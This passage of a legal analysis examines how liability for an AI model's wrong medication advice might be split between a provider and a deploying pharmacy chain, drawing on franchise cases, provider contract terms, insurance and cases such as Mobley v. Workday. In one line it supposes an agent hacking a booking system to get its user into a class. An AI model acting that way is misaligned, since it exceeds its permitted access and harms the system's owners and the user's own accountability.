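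The boundaries leave a deployer a lot of room. Constantin reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) that most of OpenAI's rules are defaults that deployers and users can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. The 2025 version of the rulebook offered deployers "broad latitude", on the theory that deployers who restrict users too much will lose customers. A pharmacy chain can choose its assistant's subjects, tone and warnings, but it can't tell the model to help a customer make a nerve agent. This arrangement looks more like Shell's standards for its dealers than Hilton's manual on cleaning rooms.

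Microsoft published a similar document in September 2026, and Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) report in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that leading developers around the world have started to do the same. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's Spec sets rules of action, while Anthropic's counterpart, a "constitution" for its model Claude, emphasises character and virtue. A judge used to franchise manuals might find fewer fixed rules in Anthropic's document, but a company that trains a character into its model doesn't obviously control it less than one that sets rules.

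A restaurant manual works only if the franchisee makes its staff follow it. A provider doesn't need the deployer to enforce its rules, because it trains the model to follow them before the deployer starts using it. It can also intervene later. OpenAI may insert system messages that outrank anything the deployer writes, and the deployer may not know about them. Some models reason in text before they answer, and OpenAI shows deployers at most a summary of that text, partly because it may contain material that breaks the rules and partly for competitive reasons. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin excused Arby's in part because Arby's couldn't step in and manage the restaurant's staff. OpenAI can at least send the model an instruction, which is the closest thing a provider has to daily control.

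However, the model doesn't follow instructions perfectly. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why the company's models depart from the Model Spec. Training may lag behind a revision or teach something the company didn't intend. No training covers every situation that arises in use. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently when the situation changes. A provider therefore has a good deal of control over a model's tendencies but much less over any single answer.

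Franchisors also inspect their franchisees. Domino's visited its Pennsylvania franchisee only a few times a year, and OpenAI's logs and automated checks amount to far more frequent inspection. But those checks screen for abuse, so they would probably miss a wrong answer about tablets that was worded politely and confidently.

A model provider can close a customer's account, much as a franchisor can end a franchise. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) warned that misuse could lead to action against a user's account. Providers also sometimes choose their customers. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company offered a cybersecurity service in August 2026 only to approved customers, in two tiers. In the Missouri case about the unfinished house, the judge let the buyers argue that the brand owner had picked its builder carelessly. A provider that vets its customers might face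 a similar claim.

Domino's could rewrite its standards without asking its franchisees, and OpenAI can likewise revise the Spec without asking deployers. It did so in December 2025, in August 2026 (a revision recorded in its *Model Release Notes*, 2026) and again in October. OpenAI can also replace the model itself. Domino's would have a comparable power only if it could replace all of a franchisee's drivers at once. In February 2026 OpenAI retired GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT, but did not change the service businesses use to reach its models at that time. When a provider withdraws a model that a deployer relies on, the deployer has to move to another, which may answer the same questions differently.

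### One wrong dose, four ways

Suppose the pharmacy chain runs 300 shops, puts its own name on the assistant and names the model's provider in small type. A woman asks what her father should do about two blood-pressure tablets he forgot to take. The assistant says he should take three the next morning. He does, faints on the stairs and suffers a brain injury, with losses of $2 million. He can sue the chain, but he wants to hold the provider liable too.

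To make the provider vicariously liable, he must prove that the chain committed a wrong and that the provider either had the right sort of control over the chain or appeared to be in charge of it. The table gives the most likely results for four versions of the story, and the provider hosts the model in all but the last.

| What went wrong | Did the chain commit a wrong? | General control test | Specific control test | Apparent agency |
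|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chain's system prompt told the model not to refer customers to a pharmacist | Probably. It removed an obvious safeguard to save staff time | Probably fails. The provider doesn't run the chain's shops | Probably fails. The chain decided when to refer customers, though the provider could have overridden it | Weak. The daughter saw the chain's brand and trusted the chain |
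| The prompt was sound and the model got the dose wrong | Perhaps not | Fails, because there is no wrong to pass on to the provider | Fails for want of a wrong, even though the provider controlled the training behind the answer | Fails, because this theory also needs a wrong by the chain |
| The chain's fine-tuning weakened a safeguard | Yes, if reasonable testing would have revealed the change | Probably fails. Hosting the training doesn't amount to running the business | Arguable. The provider could screen the data and reject the result, but the chain chose the examples | Weak, unless the provider's advertising led the daughter to think that it stood behind the assistant |
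| The chain ran downloaded weights on its own machines | Yes, if it skipped reasonable checks | Fails. The provider controls none of the daily business | Fails. The provider could neither see the conversation nor stop it | Very weak. A model's name doesn't suggest that its maker runs the service |

The general control test helps the father so little because the assistant is a small part of the chain's business. Coryell won in Pennsylvania because Domino's had rules for nearly everything that happened in the store. The provider, by contrast, has no say over the chain's staff, prices or stock.

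The result could be different for a start-up that only answered questions about medicines with the provider's model. A plaintiff could list the ranking of instructions, the unseen messages, the logs and the power to withdraw the model, and argue that the provider controlled nearly all of the start-up's daily business. A 1978 decision offers some support. A federal appeals court revived a claim against the franchisor of a drug store because the franchise agreement described the franchisor's rights so broadly that nobody could tell how far they went. But the Supreme Court of Wisconsin listed that decision among a few older ones whose approach later courts have rejected.

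It would be odd for a provider's liability for the same wrong answer to depend on whether its customer also sold other products, such as shampoo, but there is some reason for it. One purpose of vicarious liability is to cover cases where the party directly at fault can't pay, which is often the case, and a start-up is less likely than a 300-shop chain to have $2 million.

#### The chain removed the referral

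Under the specific control test, the harmful activity was deciding when a customer should talk to a pharmacist, and the chain made that decision. The father's best argument is that a right of control counts even if it is unused. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) also cites this rule in discussing AI agents. Here, the provider could have made referral a hard rule or inserted a message that overrode the chain's.

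The provider would answer that every supplier could impose more rules than it does. It also serves every trade. OpenAI compares AI to basic internet infrastructure and says it imposes root rules only when it believes a broad range of developers and users need them, so a root rule about blood-pressure tablets is unlikely. If the power to write another rule counted as control, franchisors would nearly always be liable, which the Wisconsin judges wanted to avoid. The provider probably has the stronger argument as long as it leaves referrals to its customers. Its position would be weaker if it read the chain's prompt, saw the danger and approved the wording.

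The answer affects how much the provider would owe. A vicariously liable provider would owe the father the whole $2 million, though it could try to recover the money from the chain. If a jury instead found the provider itself careless, for example in training a model to obey such an instruction, and assigned it 15% of the responsibility, as with Massage Heights, it would owe $300,000 in a state that limits each wrongdoer to its own share.

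#### The prompt was sound

Now suppose the chain configured the model to give doses only from the current leaflet and to refer anyone in doubt to a pharmacist, and tested it on several thousand questions. The model still gives the dose as three tablets. The chain may have done nothing wrong, in which case the provider has nothing to be vicariously liable for. The model's mistake can't make the provider vicariously liable either, because software is not a legal person and can't owe anyone a duty of care.

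A court could get round this by treating the model as the chain's employee. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists an employer's vicarious liability among the American doctrines that could apply to AI agents, if someone can show control. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues that the doctrine fits awkwardly, using the example of an AI agent that screens job applicants by itself. The agent's choices may reflect neither company policy nor any employee's intention, so the employer may lack the control that the doctrine requires. Even if a court did treat the model as an employee, it would be the chain's employee, and the father would still need another argument to hold the provider liable.

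Liability might even run in the opposite direction. A footnote in *Kerl* mentions an exception for duties so important that a company remains responsible for them even when it gets someone else to perform them. If a court put advice about doses in that class, the chain would be liable for the provider's carelessness.

The father's better claim is directly against the provider, for negligence or a defective product. If the provider were OpenAI, its own documents would help him show that it foresaw the danger. The 2025 Model Spec gives "incorrect medication dosages" as an example of a mistake a model may make even when it understands the task. By Mowshowitz's account, the 2026 version has a wider category of "failures originating with GPT", separate from harmful instructions by users or developers. Neither is an admission of negligence, so the father must still show that reasonable care would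 have prevented this answer. The provider will argue that no amount of training prevents every mistake.

The Future of Life Institute's *Product Liability Model Bill* (2026) is a draft law from a group that campaigns for stricter rules on AI. It would have lawmakers find that frontier developers are best placed to prevent harm because they have almost exclusive access to the design choices, training data, test results and control mechanisms that determine whether a model is reasonably safe. That claim fits this version of the story well, because the chain couldn't retrain the model, but it fits much less well when the chain itself has removed the referral. If the father can't prove either carelessness or a defect, he bears the $2 million himself.

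#### The fine-tuning weakened a safeguard

Suppose the original model asked about kidney disease before it discussed doses. The chain fine-tuned it on 5,000 answers by its own pharmacists, who hadn't needed to ask because they had each customer's records in front of them. Every answer was correct, but the fine-tuned model stopped asking, and the father has kidney disease. Whether the chain was careless depends on whether ordinary testing would have revealed the change, which is hard to judge because fine-tuning can affect a model in unexpected ways.

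The specific control test is most likely to be met when the harm comes from fine-tuning on the provider's service, because the provider took part in that activity. OpenAI's *Business terms* allow customers to use a model's output to fine-tune models in OpenAI's service, though the company is now winding down self-service fine-tuning. Microsoft screens the data and can reject the finished model, which gives it some control over the fine-tuning, whereas Arby's had no control over the supervision of Harvey Pierce.

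But the screening checks for harmful content, which the pharmacists' answers didn't contain, and it doesn't give a host control over whether the model asks about kidneys. A judge who applied the specific control test would probably reason as the Supreme Court of Texas did in the massage case, where control over the wrong part of the business wasn't enough.

The father might do better by arguing that the provider undertook to check the model. Texas law allows a claim for negligent undertaking when a company undertakes to provide a service that it should know others need for their protection, does so carelessly, and either increases the danger or causes harm because someone relied on it. Hagman lost on this theory because the contract had left safety to the franchisee, and the court said that asking others to reduce a danger is not an undertaking. A provider that runs safety tests itself has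 done more than ask. If the chain skipped its own tests because the provider's had found no problem, this claim could be stronger than any based on the provider's control of the chain.

#### The chain ran downloaded weights

A provider loses almost all control when the chain runs downloaded weights, though it may keep some influence. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) observes that businesses using published weights, such as Llama's or Mistral's, still depend on the original company for things like the model's parameters and licence conditions. But a right to enforce a licence is weaker than the rights of inspection and termination that were not enough to make Arby's liable.

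The father could still sue the provider for negligently releasing the model. In a *Yale Journal on Regulation* article that The ALI Adviser summarises, Ramakrishnan argues that only negligence is broad enough to cover the important ways developers might cause serious harm. He includes open releases and giving a particular recipient a model that has no defect. On that view, giving up control after release wouldn't protect a company that should not have released the model.

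The control tests by themselves would give the provider an incentive to exercise less control. Franchisors already respond to this incentive. Emerson (2022) observes in *Franchisors in a Jam* that they set up oversight cautiously so that it doesn't become control of daily operations.

#### Whose assistant did the daughter think it was?

Apparent agency adds little in any of the four versions, because customers see the chain's name. Few people who notice a model's name in small type would think its maker runs the pharmacy. The father also never saw the assistant, so he would have to argue that he relied on it through his daughter.

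The claim would be stronger if she had found the assistant inside the provider's own app. The 2025 Model Spec describes extensions to ChatGPT, such as "custom GPTs", that outside businesses create. A customer who opens one sees OpenAI's name and design, much as the woman who bit the sapphire saw McDonald's.

### How far the comparison holds

The most serious objection to the franchise comparison is that a provider makes the model that gives the answer, while a franchisor doesn't create its franchisees' staff. This difference doesn't help the provider much. Patterson lost to Domino's because the franchisee hired, trained and disciplined its own employees. If we treat the model as the employee, the provider did most of the training and can withdraw the model altogether. A court might well find that the provider has more control over the model's behavior than any franchisor has over a franchisee's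 employees.

The provider's best reply is that product liability law already covers makers. If a franchisor sold its restaurants a faulty fryer that burned a customer, the customer could sue the franchisor as the supplier, no matter who ran the kitchen. The reply is correct, but it only moves the father's claim from vicarious liability to direct liability. A fryer is plainly a product, and his claim would then depend on whether courts will treat a model as one too.

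An agency that supplies temporary workers may be a closer comparison than a franchisor. When a firm lends a builder a crane with its driver and the driver drops a load, courts commonly ask which company was directing that piece of work. The provider and the chain likewise direct the model at different levels, the provider by training it and the chain by giving it instructions. But the comparison still depends on the driver having been careless, so it runs into the same difficulty as the franchise cases when the worker is a program.

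If the chain's prompt was sound, the chain did nothing wrong, so the provider can't be vicariously liable for it. The franchise cases are still useful, because in some of them, such as *Massage Heights*, courts used control to decide whether the franchisor itself owed a duty of care. The wrong dose came from how the model had learned to respond, which the provider controlled and the chain didn't, so the same reasoning points fairly clearly to the provider. The specific control test may therefore be more useful for deciding who owed a duty of care than for holding one company liable for another's wrong. A court would still have to decide whether the provider had been careless.

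*Law at the Speed of AI* would divide responsibility in much the same way, holding the provider responsible for the model and the chain for its prompt. Any such division gets difficult when two layers fail together. If the pharmacists' examples taught the model to skip a question, and the original training had already made it too confident, a jury couldn't work out how to split the $2 million from control alone.

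Agency also requires one party to act on another's behalf, and both to agree to it. The chain answers its own customers for its own profit, and it pays the provider. Franchisees also work for themselves and pay the franchisor, and that didn't protect Domino's in Pennsylvania. But Robizza sold Domino's pizza under the Domino's name, while the chain sells tablets unrelated to the provider. A judge could reasonably reject the vicarious claim on that ground without applying either control test.

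Complete control has never been the test for liability, and employers are liable for many of the unexpected things their employees do. *Inherent and emergent liability issues* points out that human agents have to interpret even detailed instructions and may not do what the principal expected. Providers might still argue that nobody really controls a model. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites a related view from the legal scholar Miriam Buiten, that developers and users should share liability because neither has complete control over an autonomous system.

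An employer is generally not liable once an employee has gone off on business of his own, which old cases call a "frolic". It isn't clear how this rule would apply to an agent that hacks a booking system to get its user into a fitness class, because the method is outrageous but the agent is still trying to do what the user asked.

Some of the reasons courts gave for protecting franchisors apply less well to AI providers. Arby's could say it needed detailed rules to meet its duty to police its trademark. The AI provider's trademark isn't on the chain's shops, and brand protection explains only some of the provider's rules. The 2025 Model Spec lists protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm as one of three goals, but another is preventing serious harm to users and others. A provider would do better to rely on the Texas court's tolerance of safety rules.

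Justice Sykes doubted that liability would make a distant franchisor's outlets safer. That doubt also carries less weight here, because a provider isn't distant from a model it hosts. If the provider learns that the model recommends triple doses after missed tablets, it can try to correct the model once for every pharmacy that uses it. But the provider is as distant as Arby's was from the other business's decisions, such as the pharmacy chain's decision that its pharmacists were getting too many calls.

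## How do contracts divide the risk, and whom do they bind?

Before the pharmacy chain can use the provider's model, it has to accept terms that set out how the two companies will split a loss, and these mostly favour the provider. The terms could leave the chain paying most of the father's $2 million loss, but they don't stop him from suing either company.

Large customers can negotiate their contracts, while smaller ones usually accept standard terms online. OpenAI has a Services Agreement dated May 2025 and service terms that it updated on November 13, 2026. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded a change to one of OpenAI's customer indemnities in May 2026, so newer contracts may differ on that point. Anthropic's commercial terms are dated June 17, 2025, and its current usage policy took effect on November 12, 2026. Google's terms for the Gemini API,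 which software developers use to access its models, took effect on March 23, 2026. Its separate terms for Google Cloud are dated October 12, 2026.

### May a pharmacy use the model to give advice?

Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) forbid customers from using the service in clinical practice or to give medical advice. A chain whose assistant told people how many tablets to take would probably breach these terms. They don't cover Gemini models offered through Google Cloud, whose own terms restrict "high-risk activities". ConductAtlas reports that Google extended that restriction to AI agents in October 2026.

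OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) don't go as far. They state that the company's services are not intended to diagnose or treat any health condition, and they make the customer responsible for obeying the law in any medical use. The chain could build its assistant under those terms, but if something went wrong, OpenAI would point out that it had never offered the model for that purpose.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows medical advice under certain conditions. A qualified person must review any recommendation to start, stop or adjust a medicine, including its dose, before it reaches someone who might rely on it. The reviewer must have the power to change the recommendation and remains responsible for its accuracy. The patient must also be told that AI helped produce it. General information is exempt, so the assistant could explain what a blood-pressure tablet does without a pharmacist's review.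 But the daughter asked what one particular man should take after two missed tablets, so a pharmacist should have checked the answer before she saw it.

This requirement weakens the defence that the provider leaves referrals to its customers, because Anthropic has partly made that decision for them. The father could compare Anthropic with McDonald's in the case of the sapphire in the Big Mac, where McDonald's dictated how its franchisee handled food. Anthropic could rely on the Texas massage case, in which the court treated licences and background checks as safety requirements that created no duty. Anthropic probably has the better argument, since the chain would still choose the pharmacists and supervise their reviews. Its position would be worse if it learned from its own monitoring that the chain was skipping the reviews and did nothing.

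### Warnings for the people who use the assistant

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require the deployer to tell its users that factual statements may be false or out of date and that users should check them independently. The usage policy also requires the deployer of a consumer chatbot to disclose that users are talking to an AI, either at the start of each session or in the product's interface. The deployer doesn't have to name Anthropic or its model.

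OpenAI makes the deployer responsible for what its users do with the service and for getting any consents OpenAI needs to provide it. OpenAI allows children to use the service only if a parent or guardian agrees. Google is stricter and bars businesses from using the Gemini API in any service that people under 18 are likely to use.

OpenAI's agreement also forbids each company to use the other's name in its marketing or on its website without written permission. The pharmacy chain would probably need OpenAI's consent to name OpenAI in small type. Without that consent, the daughter might never learn whose model she was using, and apparent agency would be even harder to prove.

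A warning on the chain's website doesn't create a contract with the father. It could still affect his case, because a jury might blame his daughter for ignoring it, and the provider would argue that insisting on the warning was reasonable care. But a general instruction to check everything is poor protection when the chain has told the model not to refer customers to a pharmacist, the obvious person to check with.

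### What each company agrees to pay for

Besides indemnities, contracts divide losses mainly through warranties, which are promises about the quality of the service, and liability caps, which limit how much one company can recover from the other. The table compares the standard terms for paid services. The Google Cloud entries are based on ConductAtlas, which uses an AI model to summarise contracts.

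| Provider | Warranty | Cap on what it owes the deployer | Outsiders' claims it covers | Outsiders' claims the deployer covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The service will substantially match its documentation | Fees paid in the previous 12 months, except for indemnities, gross negligence and wilful misconduct | Intellectual property | Claims related to the deployer's application or content, or to use that breaches the agreement |
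| Anthropic | None about quality or accuracy | Fees paid in the previous 12 months, except for indemnities | Intellectual property, including claims over training data | Claims related to data that the deployer or its users supply, or to use that breaks the usage policy and certain other rules |
| Google Cloud | None, as far as the law allows | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Intellectual property | Claims arising from the deployer's data or applications, or from breaches of Google's acceptable use policy |

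OpenAI's warranty would not help the pharmacy chain much. OpenAI warrants that the service will work as the documentation describes, but separately declines to guarantee that the model's answers will be accurate. The customer is "solely responsible" for judging whether an answer suits its purpose.

All three providers indemnify their customers against some intellectual property claims, but none of these indemnities covers an injury. Suppose the assistant copies two pages from a publisher's guide to medicines. If the publisher sues the chain, the provider may have to defend the case and pay the damages. But the chain has to defend itself if the assistant gets a dose wrong and the father sues. This difference makes some commercial sense, because a provider chose its training data and can estimate the risk of a copyright claim across all its customers, but knows much less about who will rely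 on each customer's assistant.

Even the copyright protection has gaps. OpenAI won't cover an answer if the customer switched off its safety features, had no right to use the fine-tuning files behind the answer, or should have known that the answer infringed someone's rights. It also excludes answers that the customer has changed or combined with another company's products. That last exclusion could apply to answers from an assistant connected to the chain's own stock list and an outside database of drug interactions.

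The deployer's indemnity to OpenAI appears to cover any claim related to the deployer's application, here the pharmacy chain's assistant, even if the prompt was sound and the model made the mistake. The liability cap doesn't apply to this indemnity, so the chain could owe OpenAI millions for the father's claim, while OpenAI's ordinary liability to the chain is capped at a year's fees.

Anthropic asks for a narrower indemnity, which doesn't cover every claim about the customer's application but does cover many of them through the usage policy. If the chain let the assistant give out doses without a pharmacist's review, it broke the policy and must cover the resulting claim. The indemnity doesn't apply to the extent that an allegation arises from Anthropic's own wilful misconduct or violation of the law. The chain could argue that a defective model falls within that exception, though it isn't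 clear that ordinary carelessness counts as a violation of the law.

Providers have extended these rules to agents. Google makes developers solely responsible for what its agentic services do, and tells them not to automatically bypass requests for human confirmation. OpenAI makes users of its personal agents, called Dots, responsible for the agents' actions and for supervising them appropriately. A pharmacy that let an agent order medicines would have to answer to its supplier for a mistaken order, regardless of how much the model contributed to the mistake.

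Contracts give customers less protection for products still being tested. OpenAI accepts no liability for beta services. Google Cloud limits its liability for preview products to $25,000 or the ordinary cap, whichever is less, but any exception in the main contract for death or injury caused by negligence still applies.

Deployers that download a model are still subject to such terms. Meta's licence for Llama 4, dated April 5, 2025, supplies the model "as is" and requires the user to indemnify Meta against third-party claims related to its use. The accompanying policy prohibits the unlicensed practice of medicine and requires deployers to disclose known dangers to their users. Many other downloadable models use the Apache 2.0 licence, which also disclaims warranties but doesn't require an ordinary user to indemnify the model's maker.

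### Rights to watch and to cut off

Providers reserve the right to check how deployers use their models and to cut off their access. Anthropic runs systems to detect breaches of its usage policy, and it may warn a customer or slow, suspend or end the customer's access. It can also demand information about how a customer is using the service. Google logs the prompts and answers of paying Gemini API customers for a limited time to detect abuse and meet legal demands. An application that loosens Google's safety settings may need Google's approval.

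OpenAI may suspend a customer for breaking its policies or to deal with a security emergency. It promises to make reasonable efforts to give notice and, in an emergency, to keep the suspension narrow. It can also ask the customer to remove a particular user, and can remove that user itself if the customer doesn't act promptly. According to ConductAtlas, Google Cloud may suspend a customer that fails to fix a breach of its acceptable use policy within 24 hours.

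Like Arby's powers over its restaurant, these rights probably don't amount to control of daily work, but they could help the father in a negligence claim. If a provider had noticed the dangerous advice and had the power to stop it, the father could argue that the provider was careless to keep serving the chain.

Suspension can also cause losses. If the chain's staff have come to rely on the assistant, they may struggle to handle customers' questions without it. Anthropic may suspend service if, among other reasons, serving the customer would become materially more expensive, and it accepts no liability for the customer's losses from any suspension.

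### Why the contract doesn't bind the father

The father never agreed to the provider's cap or to its arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, so neither binds him. He can sue the provider for the full amount the law allows. His daughter may have accepted the pharmacy's terms when she opened the assistant, but she couldn't normally give up her father's claim for his own injury.

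The contract can still affect his lawsuit. Under OpenAI's agreement, the company that pays an indemnity controls the defence of the claim. If the father sued OpenAI, the chain could therefore choose OpenAI's lawyers. The chain would normally want to blame the model, but the indemnity would require it to cover any share of the damages it shifted to OpenAI. It would therefore have little reason to investigate how OpenAI trained the model, though the father's own lawyers could still demand the evidence.

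Contracts often state that the two companies are independent and that neither acts for the other. Grueneberg, Schneiderman and Chiu (2016), in *Drafting Franchise Agreements After Patterson v. Domino's*, report that most franchise agreements have such a clause. Their law firm represented Domino's in *Patterson*, where the court counted the clause in the company's favour. But they describe a 1993 Florida case, *Parker v. Domino's Pizza*, in which the judges considered the right of control rather than the parties' "descriptive labels" and revived a claim over a delivery driver's accident. A similar clause didn't protect Domino's in Pennsylvania either.

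A contract's operative terms usually matter more than the name it gives the relationship. Grueneberg and colleagues recount that a California court declined to treat a 7-Eleven franchisee as the franchisor's agent, partly because the franchisor had no right to control every detail of the store's construction. In an earlier case, a franchisor with that right had lost. An AI provider that calls its customers independent but approves each of their system prompts would run a similar risk of having them treated as its agents.

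### The father's $2 million

Suppose the father proves his case against both companies, and the jury finds the provider 40% at fault and the chain 60%. The chain had paid the provider $10,000 a month, so the cap is $120,000. If no contract divided the loss, the provider would bear $800,000 and the chain $1.2 million. The table shows how contract terms change those amounts, leaving aside insurance and legal costs.

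| Situation | Father recovers | Chain bears | Provider bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both can pay, and no contract changes their shares | $2 million | $1.2 million | $800,000 |
| The chain has indemnified the provider | $2 million | $2 million | Nothing |
| No indemnity applies, the chain pays the father in full, and the cap limits its claim against the provider | $2 million | $1.88 million | $120,000 |
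| The chain has no money, and liability is joint and several | $2 million | Nothing | $2 million |
| The chain has no money, and each company owes only its own share | $800,000 | Nothing | $800,000 |

The indemnity moves the whole loss to the chain only if it covers the provider's own fault. Courts in many American states are reluctant to read a general indemnity that way unless the wording is clear. If the chain persuades a court that it promised to cover only its own mistakes, it can ask the provider for the other $800,000, but the cap limits how much it can recover.

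How much the chain can recover also depends on the cap's wording. Anthropic's cap expressly covers negligence and strict product liability, so it would probably apply to the chain's claim. OpenAI's cap limits each company's liability "under the Agreement". The chain could argue that this cap doesn't apply, because the provider's duty to pay its share of the father's damages comes from the general law, not the agreement. If that argument succeeded, the chain would bear $1.2 million. Both contracts also exclude indirect and consequential losses, and the provider might argue that a payment to an injured outsider is such a loss. If the provider won that argument, the chain could recover nothing and bear the full $2 million.

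The cap also weakens the provider's incentive to prevent harm. Six per cent of $2 million is $120,000, so if the cap holds, the provider pays the chain the same amount whether it was 6% or 60% at fault. A provider with millions of users has other reasons to fix a dangerous model, including its reputation and the chance victims will sue it directly. But Loring (2025), in *AI Vendor Liability Squeeze*, fairly complains that deployers can end up paying for failures in systems they cannot fully inspect.

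Providers can reply that a customer paying $120,000 a year has not paid them to insure against a $2 million injury. The chain knows how many elderly patients it serves, and it can buy insurance for that risk or decline to offer the service. This reply is stronger when the harm comes from the chain's prompt than from a fault in the model that affects every customer.

### Insurance, and what franchisors do differently

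An indemnity from a bankrupt company is worth very little. If the deployer is a start-up with $50,000 in the bank, its promise to cover a $2 million claim won't help the provider much, and the father may still struggle to get paid.

Franchisors commonly deal with this problem by requiring franchisees to buy liability insurance and name the franchisor as an "additional insured", which lets the franchisor claim under the franchisee's policy. If a delivery driver injures someone, the insurer can defend both companies and pay the victim up to the policy's limit. Anthropic's standard terms don't require such a policy, and the indemnity clause in OpenAI's agreement doesn't mention one. Checking insurance certificates from every small business that signs up online would be expensive, but a provider could ask deployers in medicine and other risky fields for them.

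The insurance would have to cover AI. A business's general liability policy normally pays for bodily injury, so in the past it might have covered an AI accident without mentioning AI. But Verisk, a company that drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026, including one that applies to bodily injury. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for some professional and management policies. If the pharmacy renews its cover without noticing such a clause, it may have to pay the father out of its own funds.

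Loring warns that claims about biased algorithms don't fit easily into cyber, professional or general liability policies. He advises businesses to look for gaps, negotiate wording that expressly covers AI and consider specialist products. In 2025, for example, insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering a policy, designed by the start-up Armilla, for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. It might cover losses from an assistant whose answers deteriorate after an update, but not from one that had always given the same wrong answer about missed tablets, because its performance never fell.

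### What a deployer can ask for

There is little evidence on how often AI contracts contain these clauses. Loring cites a study in which 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability and only 17% gave warranties that they complied with regulations, but he doesn't name the study or describe its sample. An online compilation of AI statistics attributes the same percentages to the contract-analysis company TermScout and CodeX, a Stanford centre for law and technology, in March 2025. It describes the 17% as warranties about compliance with documentation rather than regulations, and adds that 33% of vendors offered indemnities for intellectual property. Without knowing how many contracts the researchers studied or how they chose them, we can't tell from these figures what a typical AI contract contains.

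Caps are common outside AI too. ConductAtlas' *Liability Cap* reports similar clauses in the terms of 284 of the 352 platforms it tracks, or about 81%. A deployer is therefore unlikely to persuade a provider to drop its cap, but it could ask for a higher one for injuries. In the father's case, a cap of $800,000 would let the chain recover the provider's whole share.

Loring recommends caps that protect both companies, warranties of legal compliance, rights to audit the system, indemnities for discrimination caused by the tool, and measurable performance guarantees. OpenAI's and Anthropic's caps already apply to both companies, but they protect the customer less than they seem to because neither limits what the customer owes under its indemnity, which is likely to be its largest bill.

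Notice of changes may be easier to get and could prevent some injuries. OpenAI promises to notify customers if an update materially reduces what the service can do, and they then have five business days to decide whether to end the contract. An update that made the model more fluent but less careful about kidney disease might not count as a reduction. The pharmacy should ask for notice before any change of model, enough time to run its own test questions on the new version, and continued access to the old version if the results are worse.

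Logs help establish what happened, but the father might not sue until a year after his fall, long after OpenAI's usual 30-day retention period has ended. The chain should therefore keep its own records of prompts, answers and model versions, subject to privacy law. It should also ask the provider to preserve relevant records as soon as either company learns of a serious injury.

A promise to report incidents could prevent the injury. If another pharmacy has already told the provider that its model recommends triple doses, the chain needs to know that day. The contract could require the provider to pass on such reports without naming the other customer, and require the chain to report its own incidents to the provider.

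Test results are harder to get, because providers treat much of that information as confidential. OpenAI will give a customer its latest independent audit report once a year, but the audits cover security and wouldn't show how often the model gets a dose wrong. A useful clause would give the pharmacy the results of medical safety tests on the version it uses and let it run its own tests. The pharmacy should read the results carefully, though, because a provider's lawyer could later use them to argue that the pharmacy knew the risks and went ahead.

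Small deployers have little bargaining power, so legislation may have to provide some of these protections. One bill in Congress would void some contractual limits on liability, and the EU AI Act requires written agreements between certain suppliers and the makers of high-risk AI systems. For now, a pharmacy with three shops will probably have to accept the standard terms or find another provider. It should ask its insurer about AI before doing either.

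## What have courts decided when an AI supplier and its customer could both be liable?

Courts have not yet decided how an AI supplier and its customer should share liability for a harm. Most of their rulings so far concern whether a claim can proceed. A defendant in an American civil case can ask the judge to dismiss the claim at the start. The judge then assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and considers whether they would make a valid claim. If the judge refuses to dismiss a claim against a supplier, the supplier has to keep defending itself, but the plaintiff has not yet proved anything.

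The table lists the cases closest to this question. No court in these cases had before it both the company that trained a model and a separate business that had configured it.

| Case | Defendant | Company missing from the case | Stage reached by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mobley v. Workday* (federal court, California) | The supplier of hiring software | The employers that used it | Claims may proceed, with no finding of liability |
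| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (tribunal, British Columbia) | The deployer | Whoever supplied the chatbot | Deployer liable, February 2024 |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (federal court, Florida) | The app's maker, its founders and Google | None, because the app's maker also trained the model | Most claims allowed in May 2025, then settled |
| *Walters v. OpenAI* (state court, Georgia) | The provider | None, because the user went straight to ChatGPT | Judgment for OpenAI without a trial, May 2025 |

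### A supplier as its customers' agent

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. According to his complaint, he has applied since 2017 for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants with Workday software, and none of them hired him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) notes that Mobley sued Workday in February 2023 but did not sue any of the employers.

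That choice created a legal problem because the federal laws against job discrimination bind employers and employment agencies, and Workday was not offering Mobley a job. But those laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, so Mobley argued that the employers had made Workday their agent by letting its software reject applicants.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but allowed a revised one to proceed that July. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), she reasoned that a company can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer hands it a function that employers traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants. She found that Mobley had alleged enough to suggest that Workday's customers had done this. It made no difference that the work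 was automated, she reasoned, because the statutes don't distinguish an automated agent from "a live human one".

*Mobley* reverses the franchise pattern, in which the local outlet is the agent and the big company behind it is the principal. Here the customers are the principals and the big supplier is the agent. The claim also differs because Mobley wants the agent to pay for its own part in the decisions, a form of direct liability, rather than wanting a principal to pay for its agent.

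A franchisor's control over its franchisee is a reason to hold the franchisor liable, but in Workday's case the customers' lack of control over the tools was a reason to let the claim against the supplier proceed. Workday relied on an older appeals court ruling that individual supervisors are not liable as their employer's agents, partly because an employer that has to pay damages will quickly correct its own staff. Lin replied that nobody had alleged that Workday's customers had "tight control" of its tools, so holding Workday liable wouldn't merely duplicate the customers' liability.

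She tested Workday's position with an example in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who use it don't know this. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination, so if the vendor couldn't be liable either, nobody would be. This is a good argument for holding suppliers liable in some way, though it depends on an extreme case in which the supplier acts in bad faith.

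#### Where the theory stops

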